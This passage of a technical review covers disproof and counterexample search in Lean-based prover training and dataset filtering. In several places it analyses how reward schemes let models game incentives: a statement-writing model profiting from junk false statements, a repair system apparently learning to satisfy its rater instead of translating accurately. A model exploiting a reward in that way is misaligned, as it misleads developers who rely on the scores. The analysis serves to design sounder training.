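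To reward accuracy, the trainer has to know which statements are false. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses questions already labeled as answerable or unanswerable. It penalizes the model for refusing an answerable question. On an unanswerable one, the model gets 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model confirms that it correctly explained what is wrong with the question. For a false theorem, the natural explanation is a counterexample, which Lean can check. (Li and colleagues also use a two-part reward to train a model to find counterexamples.) Because most of the reward depends on the checked explanation, the scheme comes close to rewarding a disproof. But the 0.3 for abstaining is safe only because the questions are labeled, and without labels it would be the same as b.

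Developers can make labeled false statements by altering known theorems and checking that Lean accepts a disproof of each altered version. A model trained on these might learn to spot the alterations, a skill that could be less useful on ordinary translation errors.

Another possibility is to pay later. The trainer records the flag, runs a longer search on both sides, and then pays b if it finds a disproof, charges c if it finds a proof, and does nothing if the statement remains undecided. The difficulty is that the longer search won't settle true and false statements equally often. Suppose it disproves half of the false statements but proves only a tenth of the true ones, because those are hard. A flag on a statement with a 20% chance of being false then earns, on average,

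0.2 × 0.5 × b − 0.8 × 0.1 × c = 0.10b − 0.08c

If b and c are equal, the model gains on average by flagging a statement that is 80% likely to be true. In this example, c would have to be five times b for the model to gain on average only by flagging statements that are more likely false than true.

Agarwal and colleagues deal with a related problem, in which a judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags but only a random sample of the rest. To estimate the overall quality of the answers, they weight each reviewed answer by 1 divided by its chance of review, which they know because they set it. A developer of provers could only estimate the weights, because no one knows in advance how likely a long search is to settle a particular theorem.

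A more promising design has the model attempt a proof every time and also report the probability that the statement is false. The trainer can grade that report with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is false, 0 if it is true). If the real chance is q and the model reports r, the average penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

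This is smallest when r = q. For a statement with a 20% chance of being false, the average penalty is 0.16 for reporting 0.2, 0.20 for reporting 0, and 0.80 for reporting 1. The model gains nothing by exaggerating, and it can't use the report to avoid attempting a proof. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a similar repair for ordinary questions. It argues that training abstention as a separate action fails, and that the reward must weight correct answers more heavily than the confidence score. The trainer would still need to know the outcome, so statements that the longer search leaves undecided would still cause bias.

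### Too many easy disproofs

Requiring a checked disproof removes the incentive to make false claims, but it doesn't guarantee useful training data. In the earlier made-up set of 1,000 statements, 200 are false. Suppose a prover early in training disproves 180 of those and proves 240 of the true ones. If every success becomes a training example, as in DeepSeek-Prover's expert iteration, 43% of the new examples are disproofs. Many would probably just substitute 0, as in the division example. Carelessly translated statements would add to this repetition, since they tend to fail in the same few ways.

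GRPO partly corrects for this, because a statement that the prover disproves in all 16 attempts has no effect on training. Expert iteration does not, so developers have to add a filter. AlphaProof's rule against retrying disproved statements is one such filter, and Harmonic's triviality filter might serve as another. In NanoProof, Kripner and Straka lower the priority of any theorem that the prover has proved with a single tactic, because no shorter proof exists. Developers could apply the same rule to disproofs.

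The share of statements left undecided can also mislead as a measure of progress. Hubert and colleagues cite its decline as a sign that AlphaProof had mastered its training set, but adding obviously false statements would lower it too. The measure is therefore useful only alongside results on true theorems from outside the training set, which they also report.

### Statement writers that profit from junk

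The incentives get more complicated if a second model writes the statements. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes such a model, the conjecturer in a system called STP. It takes a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in the proof, and returns a related theorem for the prover to attempt. Wang and colleagues, as described earlier, train a composer that combines existing problems. Their approach seems to help. On miniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem, their prover's score rose from 77.87% to 80.33%, while the same model trained with GRPO alone scored 77.46%.

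As long as the prover doesn't alter statements, the composer earns the most from statements the prover can barely prove, and nothing from false ones. But if the developers also counted disproofs as successes, a false statement that the prover disproves in one of 16 attempts would earn the composer 15/16, close to the maximum.

Some of these statements would be good problems with subtle counterexamples. But the composer could earn just as much from a claim that fails only at some arbitrary large number, which the prover occasionally finds by chance. The prover would then spend its time guessing, and both models would receive high rewards for it.

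The simplest protection is to reward the prover for disproofs but reward the composer only for statements that the prover proves. The developers can also penalize the composer for statements that the prover disproves and give it a reward of 0 for undecided ones.

AlphaProof's developers largely avoided the problem because they didn't reward any model for writing difficult statements. They improved their translator by fine-tuning it on translations that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to versions written by people, so a careless translation had no advantage. During long searches on hard problems, AlphaProof also trains on hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem. A Gemini model writes many of these from a prompt with examples, and simple programs produce others by altering hypotheses or goals. Many of the variants are presumably false, and AlphaProof tries to disprove variants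 as well as prove them, but neither the Gemini model nor the programs are rewarded for producing false ones.

### An experiment that no one seems to have run

These claims rest more on argument than on measurement. There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trains the same prover on the same statements and changes only whether a disproof earns a reward. Hubert and colleagues show how the shares of proved, disproved and undecided statements changed during training, but they don't compare AlphaProof with a version that never tried to disprove anything. It is therefore unknown whether practice at disproof makes a prover better or worse at proving true theorems, or has little effect.

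NanoProof would be a practical system for testing this. Its code, data and trained model are public. It follows AlphaProof's method but, as Kripner and Straka describe it, searches only for proofs. It trains on about 97,000 autoformalized statements and gives low priority to those it never proves. One run of reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four accelerator cards. Three independent runs scored between 51.2% and 51.6% on miniF2F's validation problems, so a difference of two or three percentage points would be easy to see. Kripner and Straka acknowledge that they lacked the computing power for proper ablations and ablated only one of their search techniques.

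A good test would compare disprove rates of 0% and 50% at the same total computation, measuring both versions on true theorems and on known false statements. It would also need a third version with no disproofs and half the computation, because a 50% disprove rate halves the number of proof attempts. Without that version, a lower score on true theorems at the 50% rate could be due to less practice at proving them rather than to the disproofs themselves.

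## Can a model be trained to find counterexamples?

Training can make small models much better at finding counterexamples, at least for statements like those they trained on. The main evidence comes from *Learning to Disprove*, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model to propose counterexamples and another to prove in Lean that they work. They did this because most theorems in the available proof collections are claims about every case, and few are claims that a suitable case exists. A disproof by counterexample is the second kind, so provers get little practice at it. Some developers add disproofs of statements that their provers failed to prove, but these are a small part of the data.

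### Breaking true theorems

Li and colleagues make false statements by taking a theorem with a Lean proof and deleting a hypothesis that the proof uses. The task is then to find a case that meets the remaining hypotheses but fails the conclusion. A Lean tactic makes the deletions, taking an average of 0.3 to 0.71 seconds per theorem, depending on the theorem's source. It turned 321,929 theorems into 575,039 problems, about 1.8 per theorem.

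Some of these problems have no solution, because a proof can use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need. For example, someone could prove that x² ≥ 0 for every positive real number x from the fact that a product of two positive numbers is positive. The proof uses the hypothesis that x is positive, but the claim is still true without it, so no counterexample exists.

The earlier theorem about a sequence of integers shows how a successful deletion works. Its conclusion is that x(14) is not 523, and deleting the condition that x(13) is not 420 gives this problem:

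```lean
theorem sequence_counterexample : ∃ x : ℕ → ℤ,
    (∀ n ≥ 5, x n = x (n - 1) - x (n - 2) + x (n - 3) - x (n - 4)) ∧
    x 10 = -267 ∧ x 11 = 211 ∧ x 12 = 375 ∧ x 14 = 523 := by
  sorry
```

The deleted condition suggests trying x(13) = 420. The rule gives x(13) = 375 − 211 − 267 − x(9), so x(9) has to be −523. Then x(14) = 420 − 375 + 211 + 267 = 523, as required. Under this rule, each term is also the negative of the term five places earlier, so the whole sequence consists of ten numbers that repeat from x(0) on:

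−267, 211, 375, 420, 523, 267, −211, −375, −420, −523

### Partial credit for breaking the right hypothesis

The deleted hypothesis gives the same kind of hint in every problem made this way, because every counterexample must violate it. The original theorem has the form "for all x, H(x) and D(x) imply C(x)", where D is the deleted hypothesis and H is the rest. A counterexample to the statement without D satisfies H but not C. If it also satisfied D, the original theorem would imply C, which is a contradiction.

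Li and colleagues use this fact to give partial credit. The prover attempts two proofs, one of the counterexample problem and one showing a violation of the deleted hypothesis. The combined reward is

R = 0.8r₁ + 0.2r₂

where r₁ is 1 if Lean accepts the first proof, r₂ is 1 if Lean accepts the second, and each is 0 otherwise. The reward determines how much weight the attempt gets in fine-tuning. A further adjustment discourages very short and very long proofs.

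The repaired division theorem, which assumes b ≠ 0, illustrates the scoring. With that hypothesis deleted, a = 1, b = 0 is a counterexample and can earn the full reward of 1. Setting a = b = 0 also violates the deleted hypothesis, but (0 / 0) · 0 is 0 in Lean, so the conclusion still holds and the attempt can earn only 0.2. Setting a = b = 1 earns nothing. The partial credit steers the model toward b = 0 before it has found a counterexample. But violating b ≠ 0 takes no mathematical skill, so on easy deletions like this one the 0.2 is a weak measure of an attempt's quality.

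### What the training improved

Qwen3 8B reasons in ordinary language to propose a candidate counterexample, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B writes the Lean proof. Li and colleagues trained both models in 56 rounds of about 10,000 problems, using each problem once, and kept 3,000 problems for validation. In testing, Qwen3 proposes three candidates per problem and the prover writes three proofs for each, for a total of nine attempts.

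| Version | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model trained | 26.2% | 36.2% | 40.4% |
| Both trained, no partial credit | about 43% | about 46% | about 47% |
| Both trained, with partial credit | 49.8% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Trained proposer, original prover | 30.9% | 38.7% | 43.7% |
| Original proposer, trained prover | 47.2% | 50.3% | 51.0% |

Training with partial credit raised the success rate on a single attempt by about 24 percentage points. Training without this second reward raised it by about 17 points, so most of the improvement came from practice on the new problems. With nine attempts, the gain from training with partial credit falls to about 14 points. The remaining failures are hard to interpret because an unknown share of the validation problems have no counterexample.

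The last two rows show that the prover improved far more than the proposer. The training seems to have mainly taught the prover to write Lean proofs about particular cases, and there is less evidence that it made Qwen3 better at suggesting such cases. However, the test may understate Qwen3's progress, because the prover often doesn't use the case it receives. Lean checks only that the proof is correct, so it accepts a proof that uses a different case. The proposer can then get credit for a bad suggestion that the prover replaced, or no credit for a good one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rewards less accurate.

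Both models made errors on the earlier draft's faulty version of the sequence problem. In one example, Qwen3 left the final 1 out of the polynomial that determines the sequence and got complex numbers, although the problem asks for integers. In another, Qwen3 supplied a sequence that met every stated condition, but the prover replaced it with a sequence that breaks the rule because it is 0 everywhere except at four positions.

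The draft mistakenly asks for a case that satisfies the original conclusion, which may also have affected the scores. It shows the model's answers to the faulty version, so the generated problems may have contained the mistake too. Ordinary cases usually satisfy a theorem's conclusion, so problems with this mistake would tend to be easier than finding a real counterexample.

Performance stopped improving after about half of the training data. Li and colleagues think this is because many of the problems are redundant, which is plausible for problems produced by a single operation. They also attribute errors in simple calculations and failures to follow instructions to the small size of their models, but they didn't have the resources to train larger ones.

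### Tests on errors that no one planted

The validation problems were generated by the same procedure as the training problems, so they can't be used to test whether a model can find counterexamples to other kinds of statements. Li and colleagues therefore built three other benchmarks. Veri-Formalize contains 3,000 unprovable formal statements produced by machine translation of correct problems. Veri-Reason contains 3,000 statements taken from the reasoning steps of the automated prover DSP+ on problems from the same collection. For-Counter contains 1,058 formal statements machine-translated from CounterMath, a benchmark written in ordinary language.

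In the table, "best other" is the highest score among nine models that Li and colleagues did not train.

| Benchmark | Trained pair, pass@1 | Best other, pass@1 | Trained pair, pass@9 | Best other, pass@9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-Counter (1,058) | 222 | 127 | 302 | 224 |
| Veri-Reason (3,000) | 213 | 144 | 295 | 234 |
| Veri-Formalize (3,000) | 174 | 111 | 313 | 249 |

The trained pair did best on all three benchmarks, so some of the skill transfers. On Veri-Formalize, the benchmark closest to the problem of filtering bad translations, it refuted 5.8% of the statements in one attempt and 10.4% in nine. Li and colleagues report counts rather than percentages because the benchmarks contain inaccuracies, and a statement that can't be proved isn't necessarily false.

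The special training raises single-attempt scores partly by making the model more reliable. A distilled version of Kimina-Prover, another open model, solved 18 Veri-Formalize problems with one attempt but 249 with nine. A developer who can run several attempts per statement would therefore gain less from the special training than the pass@1 scores suggest.

The type of error probably also matters. Deleting a hypothesis imitates a common translation error, since the largest class of corrected errors in the Formal Conjectures repository includes lost hypotheses. Deletion is less like a guessed answer or a misplaced bracket. Li and colleagues don't break their results down by type of error, so it isn't clear whether the trained models also got better at refuting statements with those other errors.

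The comparison is also dated, because current general-purpose models are much stronger than the four it included: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Grok-3-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The best of these solved 137 Veri-Formalize problems with nine attempts.

### CounterMath and the trouble with judging examples

A different group, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2025), introduced CounterMath in *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs*. It contains 1,216 university-level statements from four Chinese textbooks of counterexamples in algebra, topology, real analysis and functional analysis. A model has to decide whether each statement is true and explain why. GPT-4o then picks out the examples in the model's explanation and compares them with those in the textbook.

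Most of the statements in For-Counter are true, but an example can also prove a true statement, such as the claim that some continuous function is nowhere differentiable. For-Counter therefore probably tests how well a model finds suitable examples in general, and its scores shouldn't be read as the share of false statements that a model refutes.

The best model in early 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 60.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives true and false statements equal weight. It used examples in 55.8% of its answers. Qwen2.5-Math-72B used them in 76.6% but scored only 41.8, so giving examples often doesn't by itself lead to correct verdicts.

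Comparing a model's examples with a textbook's is also a poor way to grade them. GPT-4o's comparisons agreed with human judgment 93.5% of the time in a check of 100 answers, but a false statement can have many counterexamples, so a valid one may look nothing like the book's. A formal check avoids this problem by testing the example against the statement itself.

### A program that tests the proposed case

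In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) check counterexamples formally without using Lean. They also delete hypotheses from theorems, but their model has to write its counterexample as one line of Python, such as a specific matrix or a pair of groups. A short program made for that statement tests whether the counterexample meets each remaining hypothesis and fails the conclusion. No second model can substitute another counterexample, so the credit problem in *Learning to Disprove* doesn't arise. A check typically takes 0.13 seconds.

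These programs are less trustworthy than Lean's kernel. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, and they rely on heuristics and finite simplifications. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and agreed with 173. Of the 101 cases the programs had accepted, 2 were not valid counterexamples.

The deletion step also produced some statements that may still be true. Zouak and colleagues made 18,262 deletions from 6,748 undergraduate theorems and kept 4,707 of the resulting statements. They describe all of these as false, but 2,318 have no confirmed counterexample, and the review found one that was still true. A model would be right to offer no counterexample to a true statement, but the scoring would count this as giving up.

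Qwen3-4B was trained in two stages and tested on 201 other statements. Before training, it found a counterexample for 30% of them in one attempt. Training it to imitate 1,000 worked answers raised this to 34%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 46% and 49%, averaged over four training runs. Six commercial Gemini and DeepSeek models scored between 42% and 58%.

Reaching this range is impressive for a model trained on a single consumer graphics card, but the comparison probably exaggerates its mathematical ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 43% on one attempt, even though it had supplied accepted counterexamples to the same statements, with up to five retries, when it wrote the programs. Some of the rejected answers were mathematically correct but used the wrong Python name for a matrix. The trained model had thousands of examples to learn such conventions from, while the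 commercial models had none.

### Seeing counterexamples everywhere

Zouak and colleagues also tested whether training on false statements affects a model's judgment of true ones. They gave the models 347 true theorems with the same instructions as in training, for which the correct answer was "NONE". The original model recognized 27% of the theorems as true. After the imitation stage, this share fell to 0% in all four runs. When asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, one of these models called 70% false. The same collapse occurred with a second model, Gemma-3-4B.

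This is probably because the worked answers never included a case where no counterexample exists. In one example, the theorem gives conditions under which a limit of continuous functions is continuous. The model answered with the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1, a textbook example of continuous functions with a discontinuous limit, but these functions don't meet the theorem's conditions.

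Reinforcement learning repaired some of the damage, and the size of the repair depended on the reward. With partial credit, the model recognized 33% of the true theorems on average. With a simpler reward, it recognized 66%. The two rewards work as follows:

| Answer to a supposedly false statement | Partial credit | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| A valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| Meets every hypothesis, but the conclusion holds | 0.35 | 0 |
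| "NONE" | −0.20 | 0 |

Partial credit rewards a failed case more than no answer, so the model learns to propose something every time. GRPO, which Zouak and colleagues use with groups of four, strengthens this effect. Suppose three attempts answer "NONE" and the fourth proposes a case that satisfies every hypothesis but also satisfies the conclusion, so it isn't a counterexample. With partial credit, that attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a valid counterexample would get in its place. All four attempts would get 0 under the simple reward, and the group would have no effect on training.

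A drawback of the simple reward is that the model trained with it gave no counterexample for 10% of the false test statements, compared with 2% under partial credit. One of these statements concerned √a + √b. The original theorem gives a polynomial of degree four as the simplest equation for this number, provided that none of a, b and ab is a square. The test statement omits the condition on a, which makes it false. The model trained with the simple reward answered "NONE", while the model trained with partial credit found the counterexample a = 1, b = 2, where 1 + √2 satisfies the degree-two equation x² − 2x − 1 = 0.

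The simple reward, as Zouak and colleagues define it, also accepts some invalid counterexamples. It is 1 whenever the conclusion fails, even if the case breaks one of the remaining hypotheses. In one training run, 59% of the model's test answers made the conclusion false, but only 50% were valid counterexamples. The other 9% would have received the full reward in training. Giving the reward only when every test passes would fix this.

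The collapse under imitation holds however the answers are scored, but the apparent improvement over the original model depends on the scoring method. The original model often ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the main method counts those answers as wrong. Under a looser method that accepts any "true" or "false" in an unfinished answer, the original model scores 86%, compared with 69% for the simple reward in the same comparison.

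If Lean checks the disproofs, the same habit wastes attempts but doesn't produce false results. The waste could still be large if the model chooses whether to prove or disprove each statement. The obvious precaution is to mix true statements into the training data. Zouak and colleagues left them out to isolate the effect of the reward, so their results don't show how well this would work.

### Effects on other mathematics

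Li and colleagues don't report how their trained prover does on ordinary theorems. It may have become worse at proving them, or the practice with Lean may have helped. The other two studies measured the effect on problems with short answers, so their results are weaker evidence about proofs.

Li, Kuang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,025 proofs that use examples or counterexamples, which GPT-4o had selected from more than 30,000. The model's CounterMath score barely rose, from 38.3 to 39.7. Its score on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, rose from 80.5% to 87.9%. In the study by Zouak and colleagues, the score on grade-school word problems was 83% before training, 82% after imitation and 88% after reinforcement learning. The score on competition problems rose much more, from 13% to 65%, partly because the model learned to put its answer in the required format.

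Both groups conclude that practice with counterexamples improves mathematical reasoning in general. They may be right, but neither compares its model with one given the same amount of training on ordinary problems, so the gains could come from extra training of any kind.

Stronger models may not need special training. The general-purpose model in h1 found its disproofs using only Moalla and colleagues' instructions. The tool in *Lean Disprove*, which also works with existing models, certified counterexamples that a simple decision procedure could not reach and refuted no true statements in a pilot test. *CRAFT* (2026) applies a similar counterexample-first approach to claims in machine learning and optimization. There seems to be no published test of whether fine-tuning on damaged theorems would improve a current frontier model, and the results so far come from models with 4 to 8 billion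 parameters.

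## Which flawed statements does disproof catch, and which does it miss?

A developer can clean a dataset by running a prover on the negation of every statement and deleting the statements it refutes. These deletions are safe because a statement with a valid disproof is false. But the filter misses false statements that the prover doesn't refute, as well as flawed statements that are true.

### What the filter leaves behind

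If 2,000 of 10,000 machine-translated statements were false and the prover refuted 30% of the false ones, the filter would remove 600 statements. That would lower the share of false statements only from 20% to about 15% (1,400 of the remaining 9,400). To lower it to 5%, the prover would have to refute 79% of the false statements. Even 30% may be optimistic for a small model, since the specially trained pair described earlier refuted about 10% of 3,000 mistranslated statements.

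Some of the true statements are flawed too. Suppose 1,500 of them don't match their source problems, including 200 that are vacuous:

| Kind of statement | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| True and faithful | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| True, consistent and unfaithful | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Vacuous | 200 | 200 |
| False | 2,000 | 1,400 |

If all the false statements are also unfaithful, the unfaithful share falls from 35% to 31%.

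*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple filter of this kind on 1,527 statements already labeled faithful or unfaithful, most of them model translations of textbook exercises. The filter looks for a counterexample to each statement and for a contradiction among its hypotheses. It flagged 47 statements, 45 of which were labeled unfaithful. The other two, both translations of the same exercise, were labeled faithful but are false at n = 0.

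The filter was therefore very reliable when it flagged something, but it found only about 5% of the unfaithful statements (roughly 920 by the paper's figures). Also flagging statements with an unnecessary hypothesis raised the share it found to 8% and produced eight more false alarms. Some of the missed statements may be false, because all the counterexamples came from random testing, which can't evaluate many claims about real numbers. Che and colleagues are therefore probably too sweeping when they describe the missed statements as true, consistent and about the wrong thing. A strong neural prover would presumably have refuted more statements than this filter did.

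### FormalMATH's filter

In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used neural provers in one stage of building a benchmark of 5,560 problems. They first had several models translate each problem and kept the translations that compiled. General-purpose language models then translated each formal statement back into ordinary language and compared it with the original, and a statement was kept only if all of them accepted it. Next, provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tried to prove the negation of each remaining statement. Finally, 12 experts at the level of IMO medalists checked the rest.

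| Stage | Share of all statements left | Removed, as a share of those reaching the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the statement | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| Every language model accepts it | 31.7% | 65.7% |
| No prover disproves it | 30.1% | 5.0% |
| The experts accept it | 21.7% | 27.9% |

(The paper gives 32.7% for the second stage, but the amounts it reports removing, 60.7% and 1.6% of all statements, fit only 31.7%.)

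Disproof removed 1.6% of all statements, and the experts then removed another 8.4%. If the experts were right, disproof caught about one in six of the flawed statements that had got past the language models. The 72.09% retention rate that the paper's abstract describes as "before manual verification" is actually the share that survived the experts' review (21.7% out of 30.1%), so it doesn't measure the disproof filter.

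This comparison somewhat understates what disproof can catch, because the language models had already removed most of the bad translations, probably including many that would have been easy to refute, and current provers are much stronger. Still, the experts rejected more than a quarter of the statements that no prover could refute.

Some false statements also got past the experts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on the released benchmark and found 141 defects with machine-checkable certificates, including 55 counterexamples. Ordinary software could therefore refute about 1% of a benchmark that had already been through neural disproof and expert review. It makes sense to run both neural disproof and automatic checkers, since each can find counterexamples that the other misses.

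The remaining flaws distort benchmark scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 problems with proven defects from four datasets. Neither DeepSeek-Prover-V2 nor Kimina-Prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 3 of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover solved 2. False statements therefore lower a prover's score, while statements weaker than intended raise it. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, repairing the weakened statements reduced the provers' pass rates. Because the two effects can partly cancel, a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

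### False statements that are hard to refute

A stronger prover, a larger search budget or a mix of methods like the one in *Lean Disprove* could catch more of the false statements that the filter misses. But extra search can't show that the statements still undecided are true.

Sometimes a person finds the counterexample. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, built with the help of an AI agent. Several rounds of the AI's own checks missed three false statements. One of them bounded an integral from above by the area of a single rectangle. This works for a decreasing function if the rectangle's height is the function's value at the left end, but the function here was not monotone. For f(x) = x between 0 and 1, such a rectangle has area 0, while the integral is 1/2.

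Another statement was false because it lacked a hypothesis limiting how fast covering numbers grow. The covering number N(ε) is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a space. The statement assumed that N(ε) is finite for every ε, but its claim required a bound on the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε), which can be arbitrarily large. In a space of 1,000 points, each 1.5ε from all the others, N(ε) is 1,000 and N(2ε) is 1.

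In all three cases, the agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proof and proposing increasingly drastic rewrites until a person constructed a counterexample. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking the statement whenever a `sorry` persists.

### Contradictory hypotheses

The separate test that vacuous statements need replaces the conclusion with False. If the prover can prove the new statement, the hypotheses contradict each other. Xin and colleagues call this hypothesis rejection and used it to screen DeepSeek-Prover's training data. Their example is the earlier translation with an impossible hypothesis about every complex number z:

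```lean
example (θ : ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z ^ 2 = -1 ∧ z ^ 3 = -1 ∧ z ^ 6 = 1)
    (h₁ : Real.tan θ = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) : False := by
  simpa using h₀ 1
```

The proof applies the first hypothesis to z = 1, which gives 1 = −1. The translator presumably meant one particular z but wrote "for every z".

Other contradictions are less obvious. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. The problem involved the smallest period, N, of a sequence W, and the translation expressed "smallest" by assuming that no number below N is a period of W. In Lean, those numbers include 0, and every sequence has period 0 because shifting it by zero places changes nothing. The hypotheses were impossible to satisfy, so a prover could have "solved" the problem without doing any combinatorics.

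This test has the same weakness as disproof, because a failure to derive False may only mean that the contradiction is hard to find. A developer who needs certainty can prove that some case meets all the hypotheses, which rules out vacuity. Neither test catches a statement whose hypotheses hold only in a useless case, such as n = 0, because those hypotheses are consistent. The statement may well be true, but proving it would establish very little.

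### True statements about the wrong thing

Disproof misses a flawed statement that is true and has consistent hypotheses, however badly it matches the source, because neither its negation nor False can be proved from those hypotheses. Often the translator has left out part of the task. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem that asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean version contains only the inequality, which is true but easier to prove than the original problem.

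Problems that ask for an answer can lose their content altogether. "Find all real x with x² = 4" could become:

```lean
theorem find_all : ∃ S : Set ℝ, S = {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} :=
  ⟨_, rfl⟩
```

If a theorem claims that a set of solutions exists, a proof can supply "the set of all x with x² = 4" without finding 2 or −2. Hirtz and colleagues call this the triviality trap, and it is a risk for the existence claims they prefer as translations. They propose formats that force the prover to construct an explicit answer, and their system uses these where feasible.

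Errors in definitions can also be invisible to disproof. Suppose a translator defines the triangular numbers 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, and then states a theorem about them:

```lean
def tri (n : ℕ) : ℕ := ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, i

theorem tri_le_sq (n : ℕ) : tri n ≤ n ^ 2 := by
  sorry

theorem tri_test : tri 3 = 6 := by
  sorry
```

In Lean, `Finset.range n` contains the numbers from 0 to n − 1, so `tri 3` is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 6. The theorem `tri_le_sq` is true under both the wrong and the right definition, so a disproof search on it finds nothing. The last line is a test lemma, a small fact that should hold if the definition is right. It is false here, and a prover can refute it immediately.

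Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini translated the questions into Lean. Before attempting a question, the agent had to prove test lemmas showing that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly formalized and previously unproved.

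The OEIS suits this method because it lists the terms of each sequence, so the expected values don't depend on the translator. For a textbook exercise, a model might have to work out the expected values itself, and if it has misread the definition, it will probably get them wrong in the same way. Test lemmas also check only the definitions, so a translator could define the sequence correctly and still write "some n" instead of "every n" in the theorem.

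### Two answers where there should be one

When a problem has only one answer, testing different answers can expose some of these true but unfaithful statements. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, turn the formal statement into a template with a blank for the answer. If Lean accepts proofs with two different values in the blank, the template can't be a faithful translation of the problem.

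In their example, kids share 12 candies, each kid gets 4, and the question is how many kids there are. The translation leaves out the 4 and asks only for a number that divides 12. With the correct answer 3 in the blank, it amounts to the first of these theorems:

```lean
theorem kids_three : ∃ k : ℕ, 12 = 3 * k := ⟨4, rfl⟩

theorem kids_six : ∃ k : ℕ, 12 = 6 * k := ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

The first theorem is true, so a disproof filter would keep it. The second should be false, because 6 is a wrong answer, but it also has a proof. The test detects the flaw from this unexpected proof instead of a disproof. It can also catch vacuous statements, since contradictory hypotheses make every value provable.

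The method is mainly meant to save computation. A prover normally needs a separate attempt for each candidate answer. Lin, Zhang and colleagues train theirs to consider all the candidates in one attempt and list the values for which its proof works. A valid attempt earns a reward of 1 if one listed value passes Lean and 2 if at least two do. If a problem has one answer and its template is faithful, no attempt can earn 2, so the extra reward is an incentive to expose unfaithful templates.

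In the main test, three openly available translation models each formalized 626 problems twice. With ten attempts by each of two trained provers, Lean accepted at least one value for 46% of the templates and at least two for 5.4%. The problem was rarer with a stronger translator, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the provers flagged 1.8% of statements.

Further runs brought the number of flagged templates to 225, or 6.1% of the total. The researchers asked Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to judge whether these were faithful. Both models called 187 of the templates unfaithful and 17 faithful, and they disagreed on the rest. When the researchers told them that two values had passed and asked why, both models changed their verdicts on all 17. That was a leading question, so the new verdicts add little evidence. The pair of proofs is better evidence, and it is conclusive if the problem has only one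 answer and the two values are not equal.

The flagged share is a lower bound on the share of unfaithful templates. The provers can miss a second value, and the test gives no information about the 54% of templates for which no value passed. It also misses a translation that changes the problem but still leaves a single answer. For example, if the translator had written 2 candies per kid instead of 4, only the value 6 would pass.

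### Comparing the statement with its source

The most general remedy is to compare the formal statement directly with the original text, which no other check here does. In Sage, the translation system of Hirtz and colleagues, a language model called the rater checks the Lean version for missing, wrong or extra parts and assesses whether the whole has the same meaning as the original.

The division theorem shows why extra parts matter. If a careless repair added the hypothesis a = 0 instead of b ≠ 0, the theorem would be true because both sides would always be 0. It would pass both a disproof filter and a test for contradictory hypotheses, but a good comparison should show one missing hypothesis and one extra one.

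When the rater finds a fault, Sage sends the rater's criticism and Lean's error messages to another model. That model revises the statement until both Lean and the rater accept it, for up to five rounds on most problems.

How much the rater helps depends on who judges the result. On the 300 competition problems described earlier, this time with solutions supplied, Sage's first drafts compiled and satisfied an independent judge 52.7% of the time. Repairs based only on Lean's errors raised this to 75.0%, and adding the rater's criticism raised it to 77.3%. By the rater's own judgment, its criticism raised the rate from 74.7% to 93.7%. Most likely, the system learned to satisfy its rater more than to translate accurately, although the independent judge also makes mistakes. Without solutions, the rater's criticism raised the independent judge's figure from 42.7% to 50.3%, a more convincing gain.

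The rater agreed with three human annotators on 71.1% of 45 drafts chosen to include many subtle errors. On two larger sets of labeled statements, its accuracy was 85.7% and 88.8%. Unlike a disproof, the rater's verdict can be wrong, whether it accepts or rejects a statement.

When cleaning a large dataset, an imperfect judge of faithfulness can remove far more bad statements than disproof does. Che and colleagues also tested a language model, Qwen3.5-122B, as a judge. It identified 87% of the unfaithful statements and, as inferred from the paper's figures, wrongly rejected about 20% of the faithful ones. At those rates, if it judged the 9,400 statements left after disproof in the made-up example, it would remove about 2,530 of the 2,900 unfaithful statements and 1,280 of the 6,500 faithful ones. About 7% of the remaining statements would be unfaithful, compared with 31% after disproof alone.

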